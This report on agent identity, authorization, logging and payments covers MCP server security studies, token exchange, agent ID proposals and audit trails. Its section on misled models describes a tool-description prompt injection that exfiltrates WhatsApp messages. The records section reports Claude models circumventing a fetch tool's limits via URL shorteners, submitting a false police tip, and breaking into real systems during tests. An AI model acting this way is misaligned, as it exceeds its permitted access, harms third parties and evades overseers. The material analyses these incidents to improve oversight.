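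The July version also removed sessions, in which a client introduced itself once and the server remembered it. Some servers had checked the caller only at the start of a session. Now each request must carry or point to everything the server needs, and *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) notes that one task can require dozens of access decisions. The protocol's maintainers recommend that a server which needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, give the model an identifier to send back with later calls. Nwodo and Garg warn that the server must check each time that the caller owns the basket, or anyone who learns the identifier can use it.

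Companies gained new places to block requests. The name of the tool now appears in a header, so a gateway between a company's agents and the outside world can block a call to `buy_ticket` without reading the rest of the message. The client writes that header, but servers must reject a request whose header and contents don't match. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, a separate extension lets an organization control its staff's access to MCP servers through its existing login system.

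Almost all of these mechanisms existed before MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has managed the protocol since December 2025, describes the July changes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* as established OAuth concepts applied to a new setting. MCP's maintainers could adopt in months what email engineers had spent years designing, but getting server operators to use them properly is slower.

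### What researchers found on live servers

Zhou and colleagues looked for remote MCP servers with two search engines that index machines on the internet. They found 28,715 candidates, sent each the opening message of an MCP connection, and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
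| No check | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About 59% of the servers therefore required some form of authentication. The study appeared in May 2026, so it can't measure the effect of the July version. It also missed servers on private networks and many behind protective services, and those servers are probably better defended.

A server without a login isn't necessarily dangerous. A server for a public timetable, for example, doesn't need one. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

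The researchers then examined the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, of which 1,118 advertised the old registration method. Removing duplicates, servers they couldn't connect to and 316 behind strict company access controls left 119 that they could test from start to finish. They tested these with their own accounts, stopped before reaching anyone's data, and found at least one flaw in every server.

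| Flaw | Servers out of 119 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fault in client registration | 115 | 96.6% |
| Accepts logins without the one-time secret, or with a weakened one | 81 | 68.1% |
| Approval page doesn't show where the login code will go | 72 | 60.5% |
| Accepts a callback address that differs from the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
| Accepts the same login code twice | 6 | 5.0% |

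In 114 of the 115 servers with a registration fault, anyone could register a program with any callback address. If an attacker persuaded a user to approve such a program, the user's login code would go to the attacker. The login page the user saw would be genuine.

The 96.6% covers only servers that offered the old method and weren't behind company controls, so it doesn't describe all MCP servers, or even all those with authorization. Faults are also common in OAuth systems generally. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. The registration fault is harder to excuse, because operators could have prevented it by restricting callback addresses. Zhou and colleagues think developers chose the method because it was convenient and came with ready-made OAuth software, and then left out the restrictions.

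By the time the study appeared, MCP had recommended a replacement for Dynamic Client Registration for about six months. The Model Context Protocol's draft on client registration keeps the old method for authorization servers that don't yet support the new one. Dynamic Client Registration entered the specification in March 2025 and was deprecated 16 months later. Under a policy adopted in July 2026, at least twelve months must pass between deprecating a feature and removing it, so the method will stay in the specification for at least 28 months in total. Individual servers may support it for longer. An operator who switches it off now locks out clients that have not moved to the replacement. Bucknall and colleagues treat this as an early case of retrofit costs in MCP, though the deprecation came quickly by the standards of email.

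### Who is responsible for local servers

None of these authorization rules apply to the program that searches Anna's documents. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported a weakness in how hosts start such programs. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the official MCP software kits pass the command in the host's settings to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can alter those settings can therefore run any program on the user's computer. Products built on the kits share this behaviour.

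One proposed fix was for clients to start only verified servers, each described in a published manifest, instead of running whatever command the settings contain. Anthropic replied that running those commands was not a vulnerability in MCP. It said that MCP relies on the host's settings being trustworthy, so the developer of the host application has to protect them. The maintainers then stated this position in MCP's security policy.

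Anthropic's position is reasonable but incomplete. Starting a local server means running a program, and a protocol provides no way to distinguish a command that Anna wanted from one that an attacker inserted. Someone would also have to decide which servers count as verified. The argument for the fix is that most developers accept the defaults of the kit they use, and many may not realize that they are responsible for protecting the settings. A warning or check in the kits would reach all of them at once, as browser warnings reached website owners.

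The proposed fix would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a manifest and client developers added support for manifests. The disagreement over responsibility was therefore also about who should bear the burden of a change that would have been much easier to make in 2024.

### Guidance from the NSA

On 20 May 2026 the US National Security Agency, an intelligence agency that also helps protect government systems, published guidance for organizations that use MCP. The guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), concludes that the protocol has spread faster than its security model has developed, and compares its loose design with that of early web protocols.

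Some of its criticisms concern the evidence a server receives. Authorization was optional, and MCP did not require servers to expire tokens or replace them regularly, so a stolen token might work for a long time. The specification also left most logging decisions to developers.

Critics also say that users can approve too much access. The official connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, could give an agent's tools access to all of a user's public and private projects. A misused tool could then copy private material into a public project. A token with the correct audience doesn't prevent this, because the permission itself is too broad.

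A server can also change after a user has approved it. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that behaved normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. Carefully checking the first version would not have revealed this.

The NSA recommends that organizations:

- give each server access only to the files and networks it needs;
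- confine tools so that a compromised one can't reach the rest of the system;
- check every input and treat every output as untrusted;
- sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time;
- scan their own networks for MCP servers that have no login.

It recommends local servers for private data, which reduce the risk of leaks to outside companies. But a local server runs on the user's own machine, so following this advice is safe only if the user also follows the advice to confine the server.

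The guidance consists of recommendations, unlike the 2015 White House order that required federal agencies to adopt HTTPS. The July version of MCP removed the sessions that the NSA feared attackers might hijack, but in late October the working draft still described authorization as optional.

### When the model is misled

Checking access tokens correctly doesn't stop prompt injection. In MCP, attackers can plant instructions in a tool's description as well as in its results, because the model receives both as text alongside the user's request.

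The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an assistant to a trusted server that could read a user's WhatsApp messages and to a malicious server that they had written. The malicious server's tool description contained instructions for the model that led the client to fetch messages from the trusted server and expose them. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it only after its second use, so reviewing it at installation would not have revealed the instructions. An authorization check would not have blocked the request for messages, because the client had permission to make it.

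Bucknall and colleagues compare such attacks to phishing, which deceives a person without breaking the email protocol. People's susceptibility to scams changes little over time, but developers replace AI models every few months. A new model may resist attacks that worked on its predecessor and still be vulnerable to new ones, so the remaining risk is hard to predict. MCP's specification relies on users to understand and consent to all data access, which is difficult for someone approving dozens of calls for a single task.

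Narrow permissions limit the damage. Anna's token allows her assistant to read bookings but not to buy tickets, so text hidden in a timetable can't make it spend her money through that server. But an assistant that answers her email needs permission to read and send messages. An attacker who wants to leak her mail needs the same two permissions, and the token doesn't show whether Anna asked for a particular message to be sent.

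## Showing whose agent it is and what it may do, 2025 to 2026

An MCP access token covers one program calling one service. But agents also delegate tasks to other agents, and each extra step makes it harder for the last service to identify who asked for what.

Suppose Anna tells her assistant to book a trip from Paris to Lisbon for at most 600 euros. The assistant passes the job to a travel agent program that another company runs at travel.example. That program finds a flight for 212 euros and calls the booking tool on the airline's server, mcp.air.example. Anna wants the flight on her frequent-flyer account, so the airline needs to know that she agreed. But the request comes from a program she has never heard of.

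### Whose authority the airline sees

The travel program could send the airline the token it got from the assistant. That token names travel.example as its audience, so the airline should reject it. If the airline doesn't check, it records a booking by Anna and has no sign that the travel program was involved. The program, or a thief who found the token in its logs, could also use it for anything else Anna had allowed. MCP forbids passing tokens on in this way, and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, calls it an anti-pattern.

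The program could instead use its own identity. Human travel agencies often book this way, and it works if the agency has a contract with the airline and pays for its mistakes. But to reach Anna's frequent-flyer account, the program would need access to every customer's account, so an error could affect another customer. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) describes a medical assistant whose AI model supplies the wrong patient's identity when it orders a prescription. The order goes through because the assistant's account covers all patients.

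Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, a blog post on how companies connect agents to tools, recommends a third method, token exchange. OAuth has had a standard for it, RFC 8693, since 2020. It would work like this if the airline trusted Anna's login provider:

1. Anna approves the trip at her login provider, login.example, which gives her assistant a token for travel.example.
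2. The assistant sends the job to the travel program along with this token.
3. The travel program proves its own identity to login.example, presents the token, and asks for a new one that the airline will accept.
4. The login provider checks that the old token is valid, that it was meant for this program, and that the new permissions fit within the old ones.
5. It issues a token that names both Anna and the program. The airline checks this token and books the flight.

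The new token might contain:

```
{ "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "anna-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "travel.example",
           "act": { "sub": "assistant.example" } },
  "aud": "mcp.air.example",
  "scope": "flights:book",
  "exp": 1796460600 }
```

Unlike an ordinary access token, this token has two `act` fields, one inside the other. The outer field identifies the program now acting for Anna, and the inner field records, for information only, the assistant that acted before it. The login provider can also leave out `act`. Trent calls this impersonation because the airline then sees only Anna. Leaving it out suits older systems that recognize only people.

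| Method | Who the airline sees | What a dishonest or misled travel program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on Anna's token | Anna | Anything the token allows, in her name |
| Use its own identity | travel.example | Act for any customer |
| Exchange without `act` | Anna | Only what the new token allows, but the records show Anna |
| Exchange with `act` | Anna, through travel.example | Only what the new token allows, and the records show the program |

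### Shrinking the permissions

Each exchange can also reduce what the next program may do. At the airline, the booking system may have to call a separate payment system. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that it send a transaction token with the call, which works only for one transaction with fixed details. The limits for Anna's trip might shrink as follows.

| Token | Who accepts it | What it allows | Lifetime |
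|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's | travel.example | One trip, up to 600 euros | 1 hour |
| Travel program's | The airline's server | One Paris–Lisbon flight, up to 250 euros | 10 minutes |
| Airline's transaction token | The airline's internal systems | This booking, at 212 euros | 1 minute |

An ordinary OAuth scope such as `flights:book` can't express a limit of 250 euros. An OAuth extension can, but the airline and the login provider must first agree on a format. Even then, the travel program could obtain three tokens for 250 euros each and spend 750 euros without exceeding the limit on any one token, so somebody has to keep a running total.

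*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) argues against requiring permissions to shrink at every step. If the airline uses an outside payment processor, it needs permission to charge a card there, which neither Anna nor her assistant ever had, so a strict rule would block a legitimate request. The airline's right to use the processor comes from its own contract, but the right to spend Anna's money comes from her. Her spending limit can therefore still shrink at every step, even if the technical permissions do not.

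The five steps above also depend on the airline trusting Anna's login provider. But the airline usually has its own authorization server. Kasselman and colleagues describe an extra step in which the program obtains a signed grant from the login provider's server and exchanges it for a token at the airline's server. The airline still has to decide whose grants to accept. An employer can make that decision for its staff and suppliers, but an airline that serves the public would have to consider thousands of login providers.

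### Agent cards

Before any of this, the assistant has to find the travel program. In A2A, a company describes its agent in an agent card, a file that lists the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it accepts requests, and how callers must prove who they are. Under the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the card would be at travel.example/.well-known/agent-card.json. The assistant reads the card, obtains a suitable token and sends the task. If the travel program later needs more permission, it can put the task in the AUTH_REQUIRED state until it gets that permission.

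A2A lets a company sign its card but does not require it to. A valid signature proves that the holder of the signing key approved this exact text. If the assistant also knows that the key belongs to travel.example, it can detect a card that someone else has written or altered. This helps most when the card comes from a directory of agents. If the assistant downloads the card directly from travel.example, the site's HTTPS certificate already shows which domain it came from. A signature would still reveal changes made by an intruder who could edit the site's files but didn't have the key.

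The signature doesn't prove that the program is good at booking trips, that the company is licensed to sell them, or that the software behind the address hasn't changed since the company signed the card. A fraudster can register a domain and publish a correctly signed card full of false statements. A card can also contain text meant to mislead the AI model that reads it. Only a token, not the card, can show that the travel program is working for Anna.

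### The research case for agent IDs

Researchers proposed identifying agents before most of these mechanisms existed. *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, pointed out that a person dealing with an AI system may be unable to find out whether it has passed a safety certification, and that an investigator may not know whom to ask after an accident. The researchers proposed giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and letting those who deal with it look up relevant information. They thought IDs were most justified where a system could have large effects, for instance by making payments or contacting people.

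*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which Chan and other colleagues published in 2025, made the wider argument that agents from different companies need shared systems outside the agents, as well as training to behave well. These systems can attribute actions to someone, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. The airline, for example, can check a token even though it can't inspect how another company trained its model.

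*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on it, to record a delegation. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links them and states what the agent may do. The paper also proposes translating instructions in ordinary language into access rules that a computer can enforce and a person can review. If Anna says "book me a trip", the system has to turn that into one flight, one hotel and 600 euros. These papers are proposals and do not measure whether IDs reduce harm.

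### Competing proposals

By late 2026 several groups were drafting ways to identify agents. Two independent proposals share the name AAuth, according to *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), a guide by a consultant who follows identity standards.

| Proposal | What it would standardize | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) | How to combine existing standards for agents | An IETF working group has adopted it |
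| Hardt's AAuth | A new protocol in which agents sign every request and a server represents the user | Individual draft, and an input to work at the OpenID Foundation |
| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | A way for phone and text agents to get a caller's permissions | Expired |

Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the login provider Okta, describe a model called AIMS. Their draft treats an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program. Each agent would have one stable identifier and short-lived credentials tied to a secret key. Access tokens would show the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`. The AI model would never have access to the credentials, so injected text could not trick it into revealing them. A user's click on "approve" in the assistant's own window would not count as authorization, because a server independent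 of the assistant must record the approval.

IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about, describes the problem as an "assembly gap" rather than a gap in standards. That fits token exchange, which existed years before AI agents needed it. But the draft leaves out how to turn Anna's request into a list of permissions, and the policy that determines which permissions an agent should get. Two companies could follow it exactly and still disagree about whether "book me a trip" includes travel insurance. The IETF's workload identity group has adopted AIMS and now develops it under the group's name.

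Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, thinks agents need more than OAuth can provide, partly because they find new services while they work. In Hardt's design, each agent signs every request with its own key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. The user also chooses a "person server", which vouches for them to other services, asks for their consent and keeps a record.

The person server also stores a "mission", a description of the task that Anna has approved. When the travel program wants to use the airline, the server compares the request with the mission and either decides or asks Anna. Fixed rules can establish whether an agent has permission to book flights, but Hardt argues that they can't establish whether a $10,000 flight makes sense for a weekend trip. However, a person server that uses another AI model to judge this could be misled too. An agent could also get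 a modest mission approved and then extend it in small steps to something Anna would have refused at the start. Hardt recommends showing her all the accepted changes each time the agent asks for another.

Rosenberg and White address a narrower problem. A customer who phones a company's AI agent can't use a login page, so the agent asks for details such as a name, a birth date and part of a social security number. The authorization server issues a token only if all the details match one customer, which protects against a model that mishears or invents one. In a hospital with 100,000 patients, about ten share any given last four digits of a social security number. If birth dates are spread over some 30,000 days, a wrong date has roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of matching one of those ten, who would also need to have the caller's name. The method does not stop a thief who has someone's real details.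 Rosenberg and White's draft expired in April 2026.

AIMS relies on existing OpenID Foundation standards, including one for sending approval requests to a user's phone and another for warning services that an account may be compromised. In April 2026 the Decentralized Identity Foundation announced a new name for another framework, which is meant to work across many agent protocols (*DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*, 2026). NIST followed its February request for comments with a series of nonbinding blog posts, starting in August with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and continuing in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

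*OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth group spent meetings in September 2026 examining whether its older assumptions still hold for agents. One unsettled question is whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. This question came up again at an IETF meeting in November. If Anna's assistant starts five helpers, the airline may need to block one without blocking the others.

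### Identities that cost nothing

As with signed crawler requests, an operator caught cheating can start again under a new domain, but an airline can limit what a new identity may do. Suppose a domain costs 10 euros and each new identity may hold two unpaid seats a day. Blocking 200 seats in one day would then take 100 domains and cost 1,000 euros. If a new identity could hold 50 seats, it would take only four domains and cost 40 euros. The limits also slow down honest newcomers, as Gmail's limits slow down new senders.

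In Hardt's design, the person server gives Anna a single pseudonym to use at the airline. If she abuses the airline's service, the airline can block that pseudonym, which stays the same even if she changes assistants. This works only if the person server stops people from opening one account after another. Hardt's protocol does not require a server to check anyone's legal identity, and a dishonest server could create any number of fake users. The airline could block the whole server, but that would also shut out the server's honest users.

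### Privacy and anonymous use

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks how much others could learn about a person if services could link the activities of that person's agents. A visit to an airline's website reveals little, but an instruction to an agent might reveal that the traveller has a medical condition, a tight budget, and a job interview they are hiding from their employer. A chain of tokens and records could carry such details to companies that have no use for them.

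Much of this is avoidable, because proving permission is different from naming a person. The airline could ask only for what each request requires.

| Request | What the airline needs |
|---|---|
| Search public fares | Nothing, unless the traffic is heavy |
| Hold a seat without paying | A pseudonym it can block |
| Change a booking | Proof that the agent acts for the person who made it |
| Buy a ticket | Permission, payment and the passenger's name |

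A rule that every agent must identify its user would remove the first two options. People may have good reasons to use an agent anonymously to read about an illness or look for a new job. Chan and colleagues focus on payments and contact with people, which would leave most such reading unaffected.

Pseudonyms only partly protect people's privacy in Hardt's draft. Anna's person server gives the airline and the hotel different pseudonyms for her, so they can't match her by comparing names. But her assistant uses one key everywhere, so companies could still link her visits by comparing keys. Hardt also removed the list of earlier agents from tokens, partly because services could see from it which tools a person used. The person server keeps that history instead, so one company sees every service Anna's agents ask to use. Hardt replies that Anna chooses the server and can move to another. Email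 users can choose their provider too, yet many have ended up with Google or Microsoft.

### Operators who lie

A dishonest travel program could sign a false statement that Anna had approved a first-class ticket. Token exchange makes this harder, because her login provider signs the approval and the program can't forge that signature. The program can still make false claims about things the provider never sees, such as whether cheaper seats were available.

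Flanagan considers liability perhaps the strongest reason to identify agents. Suppose Anna ends up with a 900-euro flight. If her assistant showed her a 600-euro limit but requested permission for 900, its operator could pay. If the travel program held a token for 250 euros and the airline accepted the booking anyway, the airline could pay. If Anna approved 900 euros, she would pay. The law does not yet assign losses this clearly, but a contract could, as the card networks' contracts did for counterfeit fraud. The airline would then have a reason to read the token. An operator that has disappeared or has no money can't pay, so services may demand a verified company or a deposit before they accept expensive requests.

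The most evasive operators won't send a token at all. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that some agents work inside the customer's own browser or app and may look exactly like the customer. Requiring identification would burden only the agents that declare themselves. Loosemore therefore recommends both checking the evidence when it exists and limiting the action itself, with spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. If the airline asked Anna to confirm any ticket above her usual price and let her cancel within a day, she would have some protection even if the airline never learned that an agent had made the booking.

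## Records of what agents did, 2025 to 2026

A token helps the airline decide whether to accept a booking when the request arrives. If Anna disputes the flight three weeks later, the token will have expired, and an investigator will have to rely on each company's records.

### What a record has to hold

Suppose the airline's server writes this entry when the travel program books Anna's flight to Lisbon:

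```
{ "time": "2026-12-05T08:43:17Z",
  "person": "anna-4821 at login.example",
  "agent": "travel.example, for assistant.example",
  "model": "example-model-3, as stated by travel.example",
  "permission": "flights:book, up to 250 EUR, token no. 7f3a",
  "tool": "book_flight",
  "input": {"from": "Paris", "to": "Lisbon",
            "date": "2026-12-18", "price_eur": 212},
  "result": "booked, reference K7Q2",
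  "trace": "9c1e5b7a40d24f6e8b3a1f0c7d5e2a64",
  "step": "51be8d07f2c6a934",
  "previous_step": "a3f1c09b5d2e7468" }
```

An investigator can use this entry to compare the 212 euros charged with the 250 allowed, and to tell whether the travel program requested the wrong date or the airline booked the wrong one. The last three fields point to the travel program's own records, which should show why it chose this flight.

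The airline identifies the person and the agent from a token that Anna's login provider signed, but it relies on the travel program to report which AI model was used. None of the fields that MCP reserves for details about each request names the model. Clients can give their own name and version, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify these and that nobody should base security decisions on them. The company that runs the model therefore has to record its exact version, or an investigator may test a newer model that behaves differently.

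The entry gives the token's number rather than the token itself, because anyone reading the log could use the token until it expired. A record should also show both the address an agent requested and the site it reached. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that its Claude models had used URL shorteners, which redirect a short web address to a longer one, to get around limits in a tool for fetching pages. A log of the short addresses alone would not show which sites the models reached.

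### How a trace identifier travels

Each company in the chain keeps its own records, so an investigator needs a way to match them. When Anna gives her assistant the job, the assistant's software can choose a random trace identifier for the whole task. Each program that takes part adds an identifier for its own step. The travel program's request to the airline would then carry this value, in a format that the World Wide Web Consortium standardized:

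`00-9c1e5b7a40d24f6e8b3a1f0c7d5e2a64-a3f1c09b5d2e7468-01`

The first two digits give the version of the format. The long number is the trace identifier, the next number identifies the travel program's step, and the final 01 means the sender may have recorded that step. The airline keeps the trace identifier, creates its own step number, and records the one it received as the previous step's number.

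| Record kept by | Action | Trace | Step | Previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| assistant.example | Hands over the job | 9c1e… | 0b77… | None |
| travel.example | Chooses a flight | 9c1e… | a3f1… | 0b77… |
| mcp.air.example | Books it | 9c1e… | 51be… | a3f1… |
| The airline's payment system | Charges 212 euros | 9c1e… | e20d… | 51be… |

An investigator can start from the charge and follow the last column back to Anna's request. If the travel program doesn't pass the value on, the airline's entry starts a new trace, and someone has to match the records by time and amount.

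The July 2026 version of MCP standardized where this value goes. It reserves three names in the metadata attached to each request: `traceparent` for this value, `tracestate` for data specific to a monitoring product, and `baggage` for other labels that should travel with the task. Clients may omit them, but any they send must follow the standard formats. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this as a minor change, although the same version removed sessions, which many companies had used to group an agent's calls.

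A dishonest program can invent a trace identifier or copy someone else's, so the identifier helps find records but doesn't prove they belong together. Monitoring systems also typically keep only a sample of traces, and only for a short time. If a company keeps one trace in a hundred, it will probably have none for the booking Anna disputes. Nwodo and Garg therefore recommend writing a lasting record for every request and putting the trace identifier on it.

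### What MCP's "Logging" feature carried

The July version also deprecated MCP's "Logging" feature, which let a server send diagnostic messages to the client while handling a request. It was never an audit record. Each message had one of eight severity levels, from "debug" to "emergency", an optional name for the part of the program that produced it, and any data the server included. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Logging* is a message about a failed database connection.

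The logging feature had no required fields for the user, the agent or the permission. Its rules also barred messages from containing information that identifies a person, which would have been useful in an audit. That ban was already in the Model Context Protocol specification of November 2024. Clients could save the messages but didn't have to, and server operators could leave out anything they wanted to hide.

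MCP's maintainers now suggest that local servers write log messages to their standard error output, and that others use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. The old logging feature stays in the specification until at least late July 2027. Removing it will take away a debugging aid but will not leave companies that want an audit trail any worse off.

### Should the protocol require records?

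Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, argues that most companies assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorized it, until an incident forces them to look. Duraphe credits the July version of MCP with giving companies central control over which agents may reach which systems, but says the protocol still lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. This is too strong on tracing, since MCP now has standard fields for it, but fair on logging, because two servers can both follow the specification while one records every call in full and the other records nothing. The NSA made much the same criticism in May.

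Nwodo and Garg propose keeping the records in the systems around the protocol. A company can send its agents' calls through a gateway that logs every call to any server in the same format. The gateway should also record the calls it refuses, because these never reach the tool and would otherwise leave no record. They give the example of an invented company with about 50 MCP connections, whose list of connections doesn't show who owns each one or which handle sensitive data. If each connection had a separate log in its own format, the logs would be little help during an incident.

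Their approach suits a company that controls its own agents. It does less for Anna, whose booking passes through three companies, because each can decide what to keep. A protocol can require each request to carry the evidence, though it can't make the companies store it. MCP servers must already reject a request that lacks the protocol version or the client's capabilities, and the maintainers could require them to reject one that lacks a trace identifier too. That would add a little work for every client, including those that call a public timetable and have nothing to audit, and a careless client could still send a meaningless identifier.

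A company can also alter its own log before anyone asks to see it. Anna's three companies would find it hard to falsify their logs consistently without cooperating. A single company could give an outsider a hash of each day's entries, so that later changes would be detectable, as in Certificate Transparency.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip that included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of a suspect.

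| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the date of notification. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so no detective acted on it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

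Anthropic's test logs and the police site's tip records both contained the tip from the first day, but nobody looked at either for 72 days. The police found the tip in their records after Anthropic told them about it.

Anthropic's logs helped explain the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had forbidden the model to sign in to sites, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. Whether a false murder tip counts as destructive is debatable. Without a record of the instructions, nobody could tell how far the model had disobeyed them and how far they had failed to cover what it did.

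Anthropic was already monitoring its tests for other problems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on 31 August, describes a system that blocks an action and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. That system would probably have missed the tip, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be using the live web. Anthropic had also run automated monitors over recent tests of unreleased models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale.

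A separate list of every form the models sent to an outside site, with the address and contents, would have shortened the delay most. Software could have put forms sent to police and other government sites at the top. Someone who checked the list each morning could have found the tip within a day. If Anthropic had still taken nine days to notify the police, the police would have learned of it after about ten days instead of 81.

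A signed request naming Anthropic would have helped less by itself, because the tip was unread among the spam. It could have worked if the police site had checked signatures and either refused automated tips or sent Anthropic a daily summary of its agents' submissions, like the DMARC reports that mailbox providers send to domain owners.

A search can also miss records that exist. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three cases in which a model had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some tests that also had access. The company came across these in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The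 tests were meant to run offline, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A log of the intended settings would have listed them as offline, so the record has to show the connections a model actually made.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found no further cases as serious as the four break-ins. After the Philadelphia case, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

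### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and let the companies that supply and use a system monitor how it works. The Act doesn't specify the exact fields for most systems, but for those that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

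Both the supplier and the organization using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

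Many agents will fall outside these rules because they aren't high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants normally is, but one that books flights or fills in web forms usually isn't. Six months is also a short time to keep logs when a problem can go unnoticed. It would have covered the 72 days that Anthropic took to find the Philadelphia tip, but a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs of a January break-in by August.

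### Who may read the logs

A complete log of what Anna's assistant did would contain every private detail in her instructions. If her employer provides the assistant, the employer's security staff may be able to read them. The log is also a target for thieves, and the longer a company keeps it, the more there is to steal.

Companies can reduce the risk by storing the facts of an action separately from its content. Security staff could have access to the time, tool, permission and result of each call for a year, while the full text is encrypted, opened only for a named investigation, and deleted sooner. Replacing the text with a hash protects privacy less than it seems to, because someone who suspects that Anna searched for a particular clinic can hash its name and compare. A hash would still let Anna prove what she had asked for if she kept her own copy. Under the AI Act, a supplier must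 give authorities access to the logs it controls when they make a reasoned request. EU data protection law lets people ask for the personal data that companies hold about them, but a log may also contain other people's data, which the company may have to remove first.

Trace identifiers create a privacy problem. If the travel program sends the same one to the airline and the hotel, the two companies can work out that their customers are the same person, even if Anna uses a different pseudonym with each. The `baggage` field is riskier still, since a label such as "medical travel" could reach every company in the chain. The travel program could start a new trace for each outside company and privately record which traces belong together. An investigator would then need that record to connect the flight to the hotel, and could not do so if the travel program had shut down or deleted its logs.

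## Agents that pay, 2025 to 2026

An agent's records may show why it bought the wrong thing, but payment rules and consumer law determine who loses the money. Suppose Anna tells her assistant to buy the waterproof version of her usual running shoes for at most $200, and it buys the ordinary version for $180. Anna never saw the order, the shop shipped what was ordered, and her bank approved a payment on a valid card.

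### Why card rules don't fit

Card networks classify payments by who starts them. In a cardholder-initiated payment, the customer takes part at the moment of purchase, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons. In a merchant-initiated payment, such as a monthly subscription, the shop charges a stored card later and has to link the charge to an earlier payment the customer approved. If the assistant picks a shop Anna has never used, there is no earlier payment to link to. If the shop treats the purchase as cardholder-initiated, her bank may expect her to take part.

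Under the newer version of 3-D Secure, the bank's software may examine up to 150 details of an online purchase, such as the device and how the buyer types. An agent running in a data centre has no typing rhythm and an unusual network address, so the bank is likely to send Anna's phone a code that the agent can't read. The agent could ask her for the code, but then it couldn't buy the shoes while she sleeps.

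Anna agreed to a kind of purchase and a price limit, but not to this particular pair. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized.

### Google's signed mandates

Google released the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply that missing evidence. Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks, reports in its guide *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) that Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards, in April 2026.

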